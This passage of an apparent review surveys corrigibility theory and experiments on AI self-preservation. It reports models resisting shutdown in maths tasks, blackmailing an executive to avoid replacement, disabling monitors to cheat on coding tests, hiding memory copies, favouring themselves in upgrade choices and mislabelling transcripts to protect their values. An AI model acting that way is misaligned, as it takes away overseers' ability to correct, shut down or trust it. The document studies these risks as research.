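"Rich enough" means that every action has an alternative whose chance of being overridden by people exceeds the total difference between the two actions' probabilities for uninterrupted results. In the example, the probabilities differ by 10% for the result worth 10 and by another 10% for the result worth 6. The total of 20% is less than the 40% chance of an override.

The test fails for any action that nobody can override. If A always ran to completion and people overrode B 40% of the time, their uninterrupted results would differ by at least 40%, which is too much to pass the test. The theorem therefore covers only environments where every action carries some risk of an override, which excludes agents that can refuse overrides with certainty, like the one in Hudson's basic construction.

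For interruptible goals, Theorem 3.5 comes close to proving that a safe agent must give up its stake in the future. Survival is a result, so an agent whose reward ignores results receives nothing for surviving. But a goal can be corrigible without being interruptible, and a corrigible agent can still care about results if changes take effect only when its current action ends. Waiting that long might suit an assistant that writes one short reply at a time, but not the overtaking car.

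A related theorem narrows this gap. It covers agents that have learned a slightly wrong version of their goal, such as one that values the reward signal itself. If such an agent has enough ways to influence its own goal, it can have a reason to tamper with that goal unless the goal is non-consequentialist. Delaying changes until the end of an action doesn't help, because the agent can tamper without using the designated channels.

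Neither theorem shows that a safe agent must stop protecting itself. The transformed robot still charges its battery and stays out of traffic, because its scores predict less coffee if it doesn't. It also resists shutdown by anyone not using a designated channel. It gives up any reward that depends on how the future turns out, though its behaviour may look much the same as before.

### Results in gridworlds and language models

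In Hudson's first experiment, an agent crosses a small map to reach a goal. Two tiles on the way each shut it down with 90% probability, and it can press a button to disable either one. Only one tile counts as a designated channel. The agent should accept shutdown from that tile and disable the other. The table shows how often agents did each across 64 training runs, on a map where both tiles were active.

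| Training method | Accepted designated shutdown | Refused it | Disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9% | 75% | 11% |
| No option to refuse | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Corrigibility Transformation | 89% | 0% | 3% |

The transformed agents accepted shutdown about as often as the designated tile triggered it. When that tile was inactive, they reached the goal in every run, so they had learned to protect themselves from the other tile. Agents with no option to refuse often disabled the designated tile instead, as one would expect from comparing 9 with 6 in the robot example.

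In the second experiment, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a signal to switch to picking only ripe fruit. Transformed agents accepted this change in 95% to 98% of test environments, depending on how much fruit there was, and ordinary agents accepted it in about 5%. Agents that were instead offered a large reward for changing accepted the change almost as often where fruit was plentiful (96%) but less often where it was scarce (74%).

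Hudson also gave 64 coding tasks to each of three language models. The models could pass the tests only by cheating, and a monitor would stop any run in which it detected cheating. The models could disable the monitor. When told to pass the tests, they did so in 73.4% of cases on average, ranging from 33% for GPT-OSS-120B to 100% for GLM-5-Turbo. When the prompt described a transformed goal, the average fell to 1.0%. The models still cheated about 92% of the time, because the transformation changes how an agent responds to correction without changing its original goal.

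This experiment is weaker evidence than the drop suggests. The prompt with the transformed goal included an instruction to act as though the model would disable the monitor, but without disabling it. The models may simply have followed the instruction not to disable it, and Hudson didn't test that instruction on its own. Hudson expects training on transformed rewards to teach the behaviour more robustly than a prompt would.

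### Five objectives in strict order

Nayebi's agent gets its incentive to accept correction from the five ranked objectives mentioned earlier. Nayebi defines them for a version of the off-switch game in which the assistant can also send messages. From highest to lowest priority, they are:

1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting for permission, and −1 for acting without it or shutting down unasked.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty of up to 1 for changing the probability that the off switch works.
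3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything the assistant says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty of up to 1 for changing how well various other goals could be achieved.
5. **Task:** the ordinary reward, between −B and B.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of these. The weights must be far enough apart that no gain on a lower-ranked term can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one. Suppose B = 1 and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.1. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. An assistant that acts without permission scores at most −34 + 22 + 1 = −11, even if it tells the truth, has no other impact and does its task perfectly. One that waits scores at least 34 − 22 − 21 − 1 = −10, even if it lies and everything else goes wrong, so waiting always scores higher.

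Under Theorem 1, the assistant's best policy in a single round is to wait for permission, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and minimize its impact. Within those limits, it does its task as well as it can. Unlike the robot in the original off-switch game, the assistant doesn't need to be uncertain about what people want, and it waits no matter how often the human makes mistakes. This is a drawback when the supervisor is as unreliable as the toddler in the self-driving car.

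Always waiting can sacrifice less payoff than it seems to if the assistant can talk. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, a silent assistant that always waits gets an average payoff of 1. If it can tell the human whether it has legacy or modern code, the human can approve only the two good combinations, which raises the average to (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

Nayebi's Proposition 2 states that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent, so neither guarantees the other. The proof uses the two assistants described earlier, an obedient one whose human approves a harmful plan and a helpful one that disables its switch. To guarantee that the human doesn't lose on average, Nayebi has to add Carey and Everitt's conditions that the human is vigilant and shutdown is harmless. The same limit applies to Hudson's agents. After the transformation, an AI that wanted only paperclips would stop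 partway through taking over the world if told to, but someone would have to notice in time to tell it.

### How much error the guarantee tolerates

Real agents would have to learn the five objectives, and they would make mistakes. For a single round, Nayebi proves that the probability of acting without permission, lying or having an avoidable impact is at most

(planning error + 4 × learning error) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

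The planning error is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one, and the learning error is the largest mistake in its estimate of the weighted sum. Each Δ is the margin by which safe behaviour scores higher than one kind of failure under the weights. The weights above give margins of 1, 21 and 0.1, so the second bracket is about 11. If both errors are 0.001, the probability of failure is at most 5.5%. Most of this bound comes from the margin of 0.1 for low impact, which designers could widen by spacing the weights further apart.

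Theorem 3 extends the bound to T rounds, with a discount factor γ:

P(failure) ≤ ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)).

Here ε combines the two errors and C depends on the margins. If there are no errors, the probability of failure is zero however long the agent runs. Otherwise the bound grows very quickly with the number of rounds. With γ = 0.3, the last bracket is about 73,000 for 10 rounds, so even if ε × C is one in a million, the bound is 7.3%. For 20 rounds the bracket is about 12 billion, and the bound exceeds 100%. The bound grows this fast because an agent that discounts the future loses very little by misbehaving late, so a policy that is almost optimal overall can still fail badly near the end.

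A higher γ would slow this growth, but the margins must also outweigh anything the agent could gain in later rounds. Unless designers cap the rewards, γ must be below 1/3 even in the best case. An agent with γ = 0.3 values a reward five steps away at 0.24% of its size, so it is too short-sighted for most long tasks.

The theorem also bounds the benefit to people over many rounds, but this part is nearly vacuous because it requires the agent's worst expected task reward in any round to be at least B, which is already the most any round can bring. Even then, the formula allows no error. The requirement is this strict because Nayebi's proof allows for the possibility that immediate shutdown would have been worth B in every round.

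### What designers must specify and agents must learn

Designers can apply Hudson's method to a bad goal and correct the goal later, but they have to choose the designated channels and decide who may use them. Nayebi's approach doesn't require designers to write down all human values, but they need workable definitions of permission, truth and impact. They also have to bound the task reward so that no task can outweigh deference.

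The hardest thing Hudson's agent must learn is how much reward it could expect if it refused a signal. To keep these predictions accurate, it must refuse some signals during training, though Hudson suggests doing this less often over time. In the robot example, interfering lowers the robot's reward by only 1, so a robot that overestimated the detour by 2 would disable the signal. Hudson has no counterpart to Nayebi's error bounds for such mistakes. If training produced an agent with some other goal, that agent could also refuse correction without penalty.

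Hudson thinks this is less likely than it sounds, because by default an agent may look only one step ahead and place no value on its own goal. A reader of *Defining corrigible and useful goals* objected in a comment that learning the predictions would take many steps with an agent that isn't yet corrigible, which seems feasible only in a simulation. Hudson replied that developers could start from a model that already knows a lot about the world, and that training outside a simulation is hard for any method.

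The reader also questioned the assumption that agents choose actions only for their effects. An agent might instead treat its choice as evidence about how similar agents choose. This could give it reasons to resist correction, and the transformation doesn't remove them. Hudson expects ordinary training to discourage this kind of reasoning but has no reliable way to prevent it.

In the February 2026 version of the paper, Nayebi is more cautious about practice, describing the results as a guide to what developers should learn to estimate, not a ready-made solution for current language models. The guarantee for descendants holds only if every new agent inherits the five objectives exactly. If an attacker rewrote them, no general procedure could determine whether the resulting agent would ever misbehave.

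The 2026 version also gives the agent a reason to protect part of itself. One of its low-impact measures penalises the agent for changing its own objectives or getting people to change them. The penalty compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so the agent has no reason to resist a change that people would make anyway. But the agent does have a reason not to suggest a change, even if it notices a mistake in its objectives that its designers have missed.

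## When does alignment require an agent to protect itself?

Suppose an AI system runs a hospital patient's ventilator, and a stranger reaches for the system's off switch. The patient and the hospital want the system to keep running, so an aligned system would lock the switch and sound an alarm. If a nurse comes an hour later to replace it with a newer system, it should unlock the switch and let the nurse turn it off.

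A proof that aligned agents never resist shutdown would imply that this ventilator is misaligned because it locks out the stranger. Any such proof therefore has to distinguish authorised shutdown, by the principal or someone acting for the principal, from unauthorised shutdown. *SurvAIval* defines self-preservation to include resistance to both. Thornley's rule against preventing the shutdown button from being pressed would forbid the lock if the rule covered presses by strangers.

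### Who may press the switch

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, only the robot's own human can press the switch. If a stranger joined the game and pressed it at random, the robot would block the press, just as it would repair an electrical fault, because neither has anything to do with whether its action is good. But a visitor who sees smoke coming from the ventilator has good reason to switch it off, even without any authority over it. The robot in the game would defer to this visitor and might overrule a careless nurse, because it considers how reliable people's decisions are and ignores who has the right to make them.

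Hudson distinguishes shutdowns by whether they come through a designated channel, so a stranger who learns the code phrase has as much control over shutdown as the owner. Thorstad ties the shutdown problem to certain circumstances in order to pick out cases where the agent is about to cause a catastrophe, but designers could also include among them whether the shutdown is authorised.

None of these models determines who ought to have authority. In *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, Davidson (2026) imagines a general who orders an AI-run army corps to secure the US Capitol and supports the order with a legal memorandum. The memorandum came through verified channels, but the AI doesn't know that the head of the office that issued it is an associate of the general. Plotters with valid codes could likewise order a system that guards the building to shut down.

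Even when the authority is clear, the agent has to recognise who is at the switch. Suppose a nurse's replacement of the ventilator is worth 10 to the patient, and a stranger's press would cost 1,000. If the machine thinks the person is a nurse with probability q, allowing the press is worth

10q − 1,000(1 − q),

which is positive only if q is above about 99.0%. A machine that is 98% sure should ask to see a badge first.

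If the machine also values its own survival at w = 5, it allows the press only when q is above about 99.5%. If it is 99.2% sure it is dealing with a nurse, it refuses, and the patient loses the benefit of the newer machine. The hospital would find this hard to detect, because a machine that values its own survival behaves much like one that is careful about strangers.

### When death counts as zero

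Whether the ventilator protects itself also depends on the score its designers give to being off. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies this for AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, and for a simpler agent that already knows its environment. Death here means the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions.

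The probabilities these agents give to their possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, so a sum of 0.9 means a 10% chance of dying at that step. They prove that every policy then has the same value as in a model where a dead agent enters a permanent state with a reward of 0. The designers don't have to choose this 0, because a dead agent observes nothing and so adds nothing to the sum of rewards.

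Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.6 per step and has a discount factor of 0.9. Living on is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 and dying is worth 0, so the agent avoids death. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, it receives −0.4 per step. Living on is now worth −4 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent seeks death.

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally changes nothing, because every policy loses the same amount. But here the agent loses 1 per step only while it is alive. If death were an explicit state with its own reward, the subtraction would lower that reward too.

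| | Live on | Die | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 6 | 0 | Live |
| Rewards lowered by 1, death still at 0 | −4 | 0 | Die |
| Rewards lowered by 1, death lowered too | −4 | −10 | Live |

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death if rewards are never negative and some action has positive value. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action when one is available.

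Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers an agent's expected total by its expected discounted time alive. That time is 10 for an agent that lives forever at this discount factor, so 6 becomes −4. Altman's terminal agent maximises the same quantity, so the shift works like a change in terminal self-preservation. A designer could therefore give an agent a motive to live or die just by shifting the reward scale. Suppose a hospital scored its ventilator at 0 for a calm hour and −1 for an hour with an emergency. Its expected total from staying on would be negative, so it would gain from letting the stranger switch it off.

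Some proofs of conflict also depend on whether the reward is positive or negative. In Saklakov's model, an agent with a reward of 1 per step may seize control to avoid a 1% risk of shutdown. If the reward were −1, cooperating would be worth about −50 and seizing control would be worth −99 minus the penalty, so the agent would never seize control.

AIXI also has trouble learning how dangerous its environment is. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be in a safe world or in one with a 10% risk of death at every step. The chance of surviving 20 steps in the dangerous world is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so an agent that has survived them puts the probability of that world at only 11%. The agent has reasoned correctly from its evidence, but every survivor in the dangerous world underestimates the danger. The agent can't learn from its own death, so designers who want it to protect itself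 would do well to give it records of other machines that failed.

### Agents that want to be shut down

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device by making an agent seek death. The agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, so designers wouldn't have to define a dangerous level of capability in advance. They warn that such an agent would itself be a risk and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is a significant design problem.

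In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. People make it useful by putting obstacles in its way. For example, they might keep the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and open the safe once the agent has finished its tasks. Goldstein and Robinson claim three advantages:

- **A simpler goal.** Shutdown is easier to define and reward than human flourishing.
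- **A natural end.** An agent told to make a thousand paperclips can never be certain it has succeeded, so it may keep using resources to make sure. An agent that has shut down can't do that.
- **A tripwire.** If the agent learns to hack, it will use this ability to open the safe and shut down.

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) discusses a similar proposal, in which shutdown is the agent's primary goal, and asks when it would be a good idea.

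Thornley's objection to shutdown-seeking applies here, since the agent could misbehave until someone shut it down. Suppose it values shutdown at 1, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per hour. If its tasks take ten hours, doing them is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, while publishing disturbing images to get shut down within an hour is worth 0.9. Goldstein and Robinson suggest a "slow shutdown", in which operators cut the agent's computing power until it can do almost nothing, then wait before switching it off. A delay of 20 hours would reduce the value of misbehaving to about 0.12, so the agent would do its tasks.

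The remedy works only if the operators can wait without serious harm. An agent could set up a device that did damage until the agent was fully off, which would give the operators a strong reason to give in. Goldstein and Robinson reply more generally that a shutdown-seeking agent fails safely, because people can shut it down, improve its environment and try again. This reply is reasonable when the failure involves disturbing images, but much less so when the first failure does permanent damage.

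They also discuss two less obvious dangers. An agent that regarded its copies as part of itself might try to destroy them all, greatly harming everyone else. An agent that wanted only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences so that nobody could disable it permanently while it was off.

A shutdown-seeking ventilator would let a stranger switch it off, so the hospital would have to guard the switch. Goldstein and Robinson concede that their shutdown-seeking agent may resist attempts to remove its goal of being shut down. The agent has no wish to survive and still isn't corrigible, so giving up self-preservation isn't sufficient for alignment either.

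### Protecting the goal

An agent can also protect its goal, and its principal may need it to. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. The program could set its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board.

Suppose the program plays one game per step, wins 60% of its games and has a discount factor of 0.9. After the rewrite it would play carelessly and win 5%. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would value the options as follows:

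| Agent | How it judges the future | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming its play won't change | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, predicting how its play will change | 6 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal to give itself a perfect score. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy that score, so failing to protect the original goal gives it a strong motive for self-preservation. The ignorant agent may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only modifications that leave its behaviour as good as before, judged by its original goal, such as a change that speeds up its code.

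People want an agent to keep its original goal if that goal is right. If it is wrong, Everitt and colleagues expect the realistic agent to resist correction, though their model covers only changes the agent makes to itself. Mao's paradox about an agent that protects its own indifference has the same source.

Designers could try to make obedience the goal. Suppose an agent receives one order per step, with a reward of 1 if it obeys and 0 if it doesn't. A modification that made it ignore half its orders would lower its expected total reward from 10 to 5, so a realistic agent would reject the modification, as its principal would want.

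But obeying an order to shut down permanently earns this agent a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards. Refusing earns 0 now and 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 from later orders, so the agent refuses. If the rewards for obeying and refusing are both lowered by 1, and being off still counts as 0, then shutting down is worth 0 and refusing is worth −1, so the agent obeys. An agent that expected to fail at one order in ten, however, would now expect a total of −1 from staying on. It would prefer to be off, and would have no reason to stop a stranger from shutting it down.

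The fourth requirement of Soares and colleagues describes the aim better, because the agent must preserve its principal's ability to correct it and, as in Hudson's method, any agents it builds. An agent that meets this requirement should refuse a stranger's attempt to make it ignore its principal, but accept the principal's decision to replace its goal.

### When the principal is gone

*Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?* (Harms, 2026) asks what a corrigible agent should do if it sees its principal die. Harms had earlier suggested that the agent should try to leave a note, finish any order in progress and shut down, unless the principal had named a successor. In November 2026 Harms argued that the agent should instead become passive. It would stop acting on the outside world but stay aware and able to think, because people can correct a mistaken agent more easily if it can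 still listen.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the principal is still alive, and that being able to reach the agent would then be worth 100. The expected benefit of staying on is 5. But an impostor might convince the agent that the principal had appointed them. If there is a 1% chance of this and the impostor would do damage of 600, the expected loss is 6, so shutdown is better. Harms's proposal therefore works best for agents that can reliably check who is speaking to them.

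A strictly passive agent wouldn't plug itself in when its battery ran low, so it could listen for orders only until its power ran out. If a passive agent ran a hospital patient's ventilator, the patient would also die if the agent's operator died. The hospital can avoid this by making itself the agent's principal, instead of the operator, so that somebody always has the authority to give orders.

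### Which self-protection alignment allows

What an aligned agent should do depends on the threat and on who is behind it.

| Threat | What alignment asks of the agent |
|---|---|
| A flat battery, traffic or a breakdown | Protect itself as far as its work for the principal justifies |
| A stranger at the off switch | Resist, by means the principal would approve |
| A shutdown order from the principal | Accept it if alignment means corrigibility; if it means value alignment, accept it unless shutdown would harm the principal's real interests |
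| Tampering by a stranger | Preserve the principal's ability to correct it |
| Correction of its goal by the principal | Accept it if alignment means corrigibility |
| The principal's death | Stay able to listen but stop acting, according to Harms |

A proof that aligned agents must give up self-preservation can therefore succeed only for threats from the principal. Even for those threats, the proof needs a definition of alignment that requires the agent to accept the principal's mistakes.

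Protection against strangers can also weaken the principal's control. Suppose one in every thousand people who reach for the ventilator's switch is a stranger, and a lock would stop 99% of strangers. With the same stakes as before, the lock would prevent an average loss of 990 per thousand attempts. If it also turned away 5% of nurses, that would cause a loss of about 500, and the lock would be worth having. At 10%, the loss would be 999, slightly more than the lock would prevent. A corrigible machine would leave this choice to the hospital, because a machine that underestimated the share of nurses turned away could lock out its own nurses.

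## Do today's AI models satisfy the premises of the proofs?

The agents in the proofs have goals that somebody wrote down. Today's leading AI systems are language models, which developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and complete tasks. Nobody gives these models a utility function, so only experiments can show whether they behave like the agents in the proofs. Three premises matter most:

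- **Stable goals.** The model prefers the same outcomes when the wording, its role or its name changes.
- **Shutdown as a loss.** It prefers futures in which it keeps running, either to finish a task or for their own sake.
- **Action at a cost.** It gives something up to keep running, for example by breaking a rule or doing worse work.

Another premise, that the agent can recognise and affect its own shutdown, is easier to settle. A language model, unlike MuZero, can read a notice about its shutdown, and with the right tools it can interfere with the shutdown. The better experiments record what models do, unlike Mao's text scores.

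### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model saw a notice that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

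Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests lowered the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when it was told to comply even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated a similar setup in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They used a stricter measure, counting a model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem and so triggered the shutdown. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 1,000 runs of each version.

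| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply with any shutdown notice | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The last version resembles switching off the coffee robot after delivery, which only a robot with terminal self-preservation would resist. Gemini never resisted in 1,000 runs, so its true rate of resistance in this setup is probably below about 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions.

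These results are good evidence against a strong terminal preference for survival in these models. They don't rule out a weak one, as Google DeepMind acknowledges. A model that valued its survival at 5 and obeying instructions at 6 would comply every time.

The investigators concluded that Gemini resisted because it had two conflicting instructions and was trying to finish its task. A reader of the post objected in a comment that this is exactly what instrumental convergence predicts. On this view, the model recognizes that shutdown would stop it from finishing, and complies only because it gives explicit instructions more weight. One of the investigators replied that this was a narrow form of convergence, tied to the task, and was not evidence of a general tendency toward self-preservation.

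The narrow form is enough for Thornley's First Theorem, which requires only a preference between a future with a button press and one without. Stability is the harder premise to satisfy, since a single sentence reversed the model's choice. But the model may have had a stable goal of doing whatever its instructions ranked highest, and misread them. In a third of the runs where Gemini resisted without a warning, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle.

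Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but doubts that this is much evidence about catastrophes. The maths test was a single task in which nothing harmful could happen, and clearer instructions largely stopped the resistance in every model except Grok 4. The effect of clearer instructions is only partly reassuring, because o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in most runs when nobody had mentioned shutdown in advance, and ordinary users may not think to mention it.

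### Shutdown requests during ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how AI models respond to shutdown requests across many tasks. They cut off recordings of AI agents at work, inserted a request to stop, and had the tested model continue from there. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator.

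The experiment used 50 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 recorded sessions with real developers from SWE-chat. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in every recording, making 63,000 tests in total. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

In a smaller experiment, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check. They also planted fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during their tasks, where the right response was to keep working. These are the results for Terminal-Bench:

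| Model | Ignored a real request, with signature check | Ignored a real request, without check | Stopped for a planted request, without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
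| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the real requests to stop when it couldn't check them, but none when it could. That looks like caution about who is asking rather than a wish to survive. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all the real requests but also most of the fake ones, so its high compliance partly reflects a willingness to stop for anyone.

Caution doesn't explain every refusal, since 61% of the failures on SWE-chat came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. A second model sorted the reasons that models gave for continuing. In 12% to 26% of failures, depending on the dataset, the stated reason was that the task took priority, and in others the model said it had nearly finished. In about half the failures on SWE-bench, the model gave no reason.

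On all three datasets in the main experiment, models were most likely to stop when told in the request that the task had been cancelled. This also fits the task-completion explanation, because cancellation removes the reason to finish but doesn't reduce a model's interest in its own survival. However, the six requests differed in other ways too.

*SurvAIval* classifies self-preservation into open objection, delay, covert action and interference with the shutdown mechanism. It records separately whether the shutdown still happens, since an agent may object and then comply. ShutdownMod mainly detects failures to stop. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score. They also tested only goals that the models received in the prompt, so the results provide little evidence about goals a model might have acquired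 in training.

### Blackmail to avoid replacement

In 2025, Anthropic published an experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in which a model managed email for a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model later that day and was having an affair. The researchers closed off most other ways of preventing the replacement, so that blackmail appeared to be the only one left.

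In one version, the model had instructions to promote American interests and its replacement had opposing goals. In another, the model had no assigned goal, and the company's emails described the replacement as a better system with the same priorities. The table shows how often five of the 16 models blackmailed the executive in 100 runs each.

| Model | Replacement with opposing goals | Replacement with the same priorities |
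|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |

GPT-4.1 behaved like an agent with purely instrumental self-preservation, since it never resisted a successor that would do the same work better. Claude Opus 4 usually resisted, as an agent that valued its own survival would. But some models doubted that the successor had the same priorities, and others assumed that removing them must be bad for the company. Anthropic couldn't say how much of the behaviour came from a desire to survive.

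No model used blackmail when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals, so the models that did were responding to the threat or the conflict. They also gave something up by breaking ethical rules they had acknowledged in their reasoning. However, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts the experiment as weak evidence of self-preservation, because a design with only one apparent way out may test how a model solves a puzzle more than what it wants.

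Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic later investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools to use. They think that in the unfamiliar role of an email agent, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story might do. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which would make no difference to an agent maximising a fixed utility function.

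In one experiment, training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's intended character cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Another experiment measured the average rate of misbehaviour across three scenarios, including blackmail. Training on examples of a model refusing to misbehave in similar situations lowered that rate only from 22% to 15%, but examples that also explained the model's ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advised a user about an ethical dilemma worked equally well with about 1/28 of the data.

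According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. That doesn't prove that none of them would, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it had concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it had concluded that it was being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%.

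They also describe a run in a fictional scenario where Gemini had instructions to accept shutdown gracefully. When its operator began winding it down, it made copies of its memory files, and it kept a hidden one after the operator objected. It wrote, "I will be proactive about my own continuity." This is closer to self-preservation than anything in the maths test, but it is a single example from a deliberate search for failures, and they don't estimate how often it happens.

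### The same upgrade from both sides

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's judgement depends on its role. They asked the model whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored slightly higher on average. The model answered once as the old system and once as the new one, with the same scores both times.

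A model may have good reasons to keep the old system, since switching takes effort. Let the new system's advantage be D and the cost of switching s, and suppose the model adds w for its own operation in either role. As the old system, it recommends staying if D is below s + w. As the new one, it recommends switching if D is above s − w. It therefore contradicts itself when

s − w < D < s + w.

With s = 1 and w = 0.5, that happens when the advantage is between 0.5 and 1.5. A model with w = 0 never contradicts itself, regardless of its estimate of the loss from switching.

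Migliarini and colleagues counted how often models favoured themselves in both roles across 1,000 scenarios. The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models and ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. This was most common when the new system was less than 2 percentage points better, as the formula predicts for small values of s and w.

A model that just argued for whichever side it was playing would produce the same pattern. The threat of replacement was not real, and the prompt had assigned the model's identity moments earlier. Changes to the prompt also had large effects. For one version of Qwen3-30B, the rate fell from 77% to 48% with an instruction to put the company's interests first, and to 32% with an instruction to accept replacement.

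More reasoning usually reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 70% with little reasoning to 38% with a lot. If these models had worked out that survival served their goals, more reasoning should have strengthened the bias. But extended reasoning sometimes led models to recognise the test, so the lower rates may partly reflect models trying to give the expected answer.

Low scores can also be misleading. In a separate test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by almost any rival, including some with lower benchmark results. It behaved like an agent with a negative w, one that is too willing to shut down.

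Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to preserve one another. The researchers suggested the models might be imitating human concern for others or avoiding harm to other agents. Neither explanation requires a model to value its own survival.

### Pleasing the grader and protecting values

Unstable behaviour can come from a stable goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether training teaches models to seek approval from their grader, the automated process that scores their work. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented documents, giving the two copies opposite claims about what the grader rewards.

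In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so more training had made the model's behaviour depend much more on what it expected the grader to reward.

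A model that seeks a grader's approval would resist shutdown if it expected the grader to reward a finished task, and accept shutdown if it expected a reward for stopping. Its good behaviour in a shutdown test would reflect its beliefs about the grader, and it might behave differently with no grader present. Højmark and colleagues also note that a model might seek approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Their method can't distinguish this from seeking approval for its own sake.

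The strongest evidence that models act to protect a goal comes from Lynch and colleagues. They asked models to label transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of cases when the prompt warned that the "non-compliant" label would be used to train such refusals out of future models. When the prompt said the other label would be used that way, the error rate fell to 3%.

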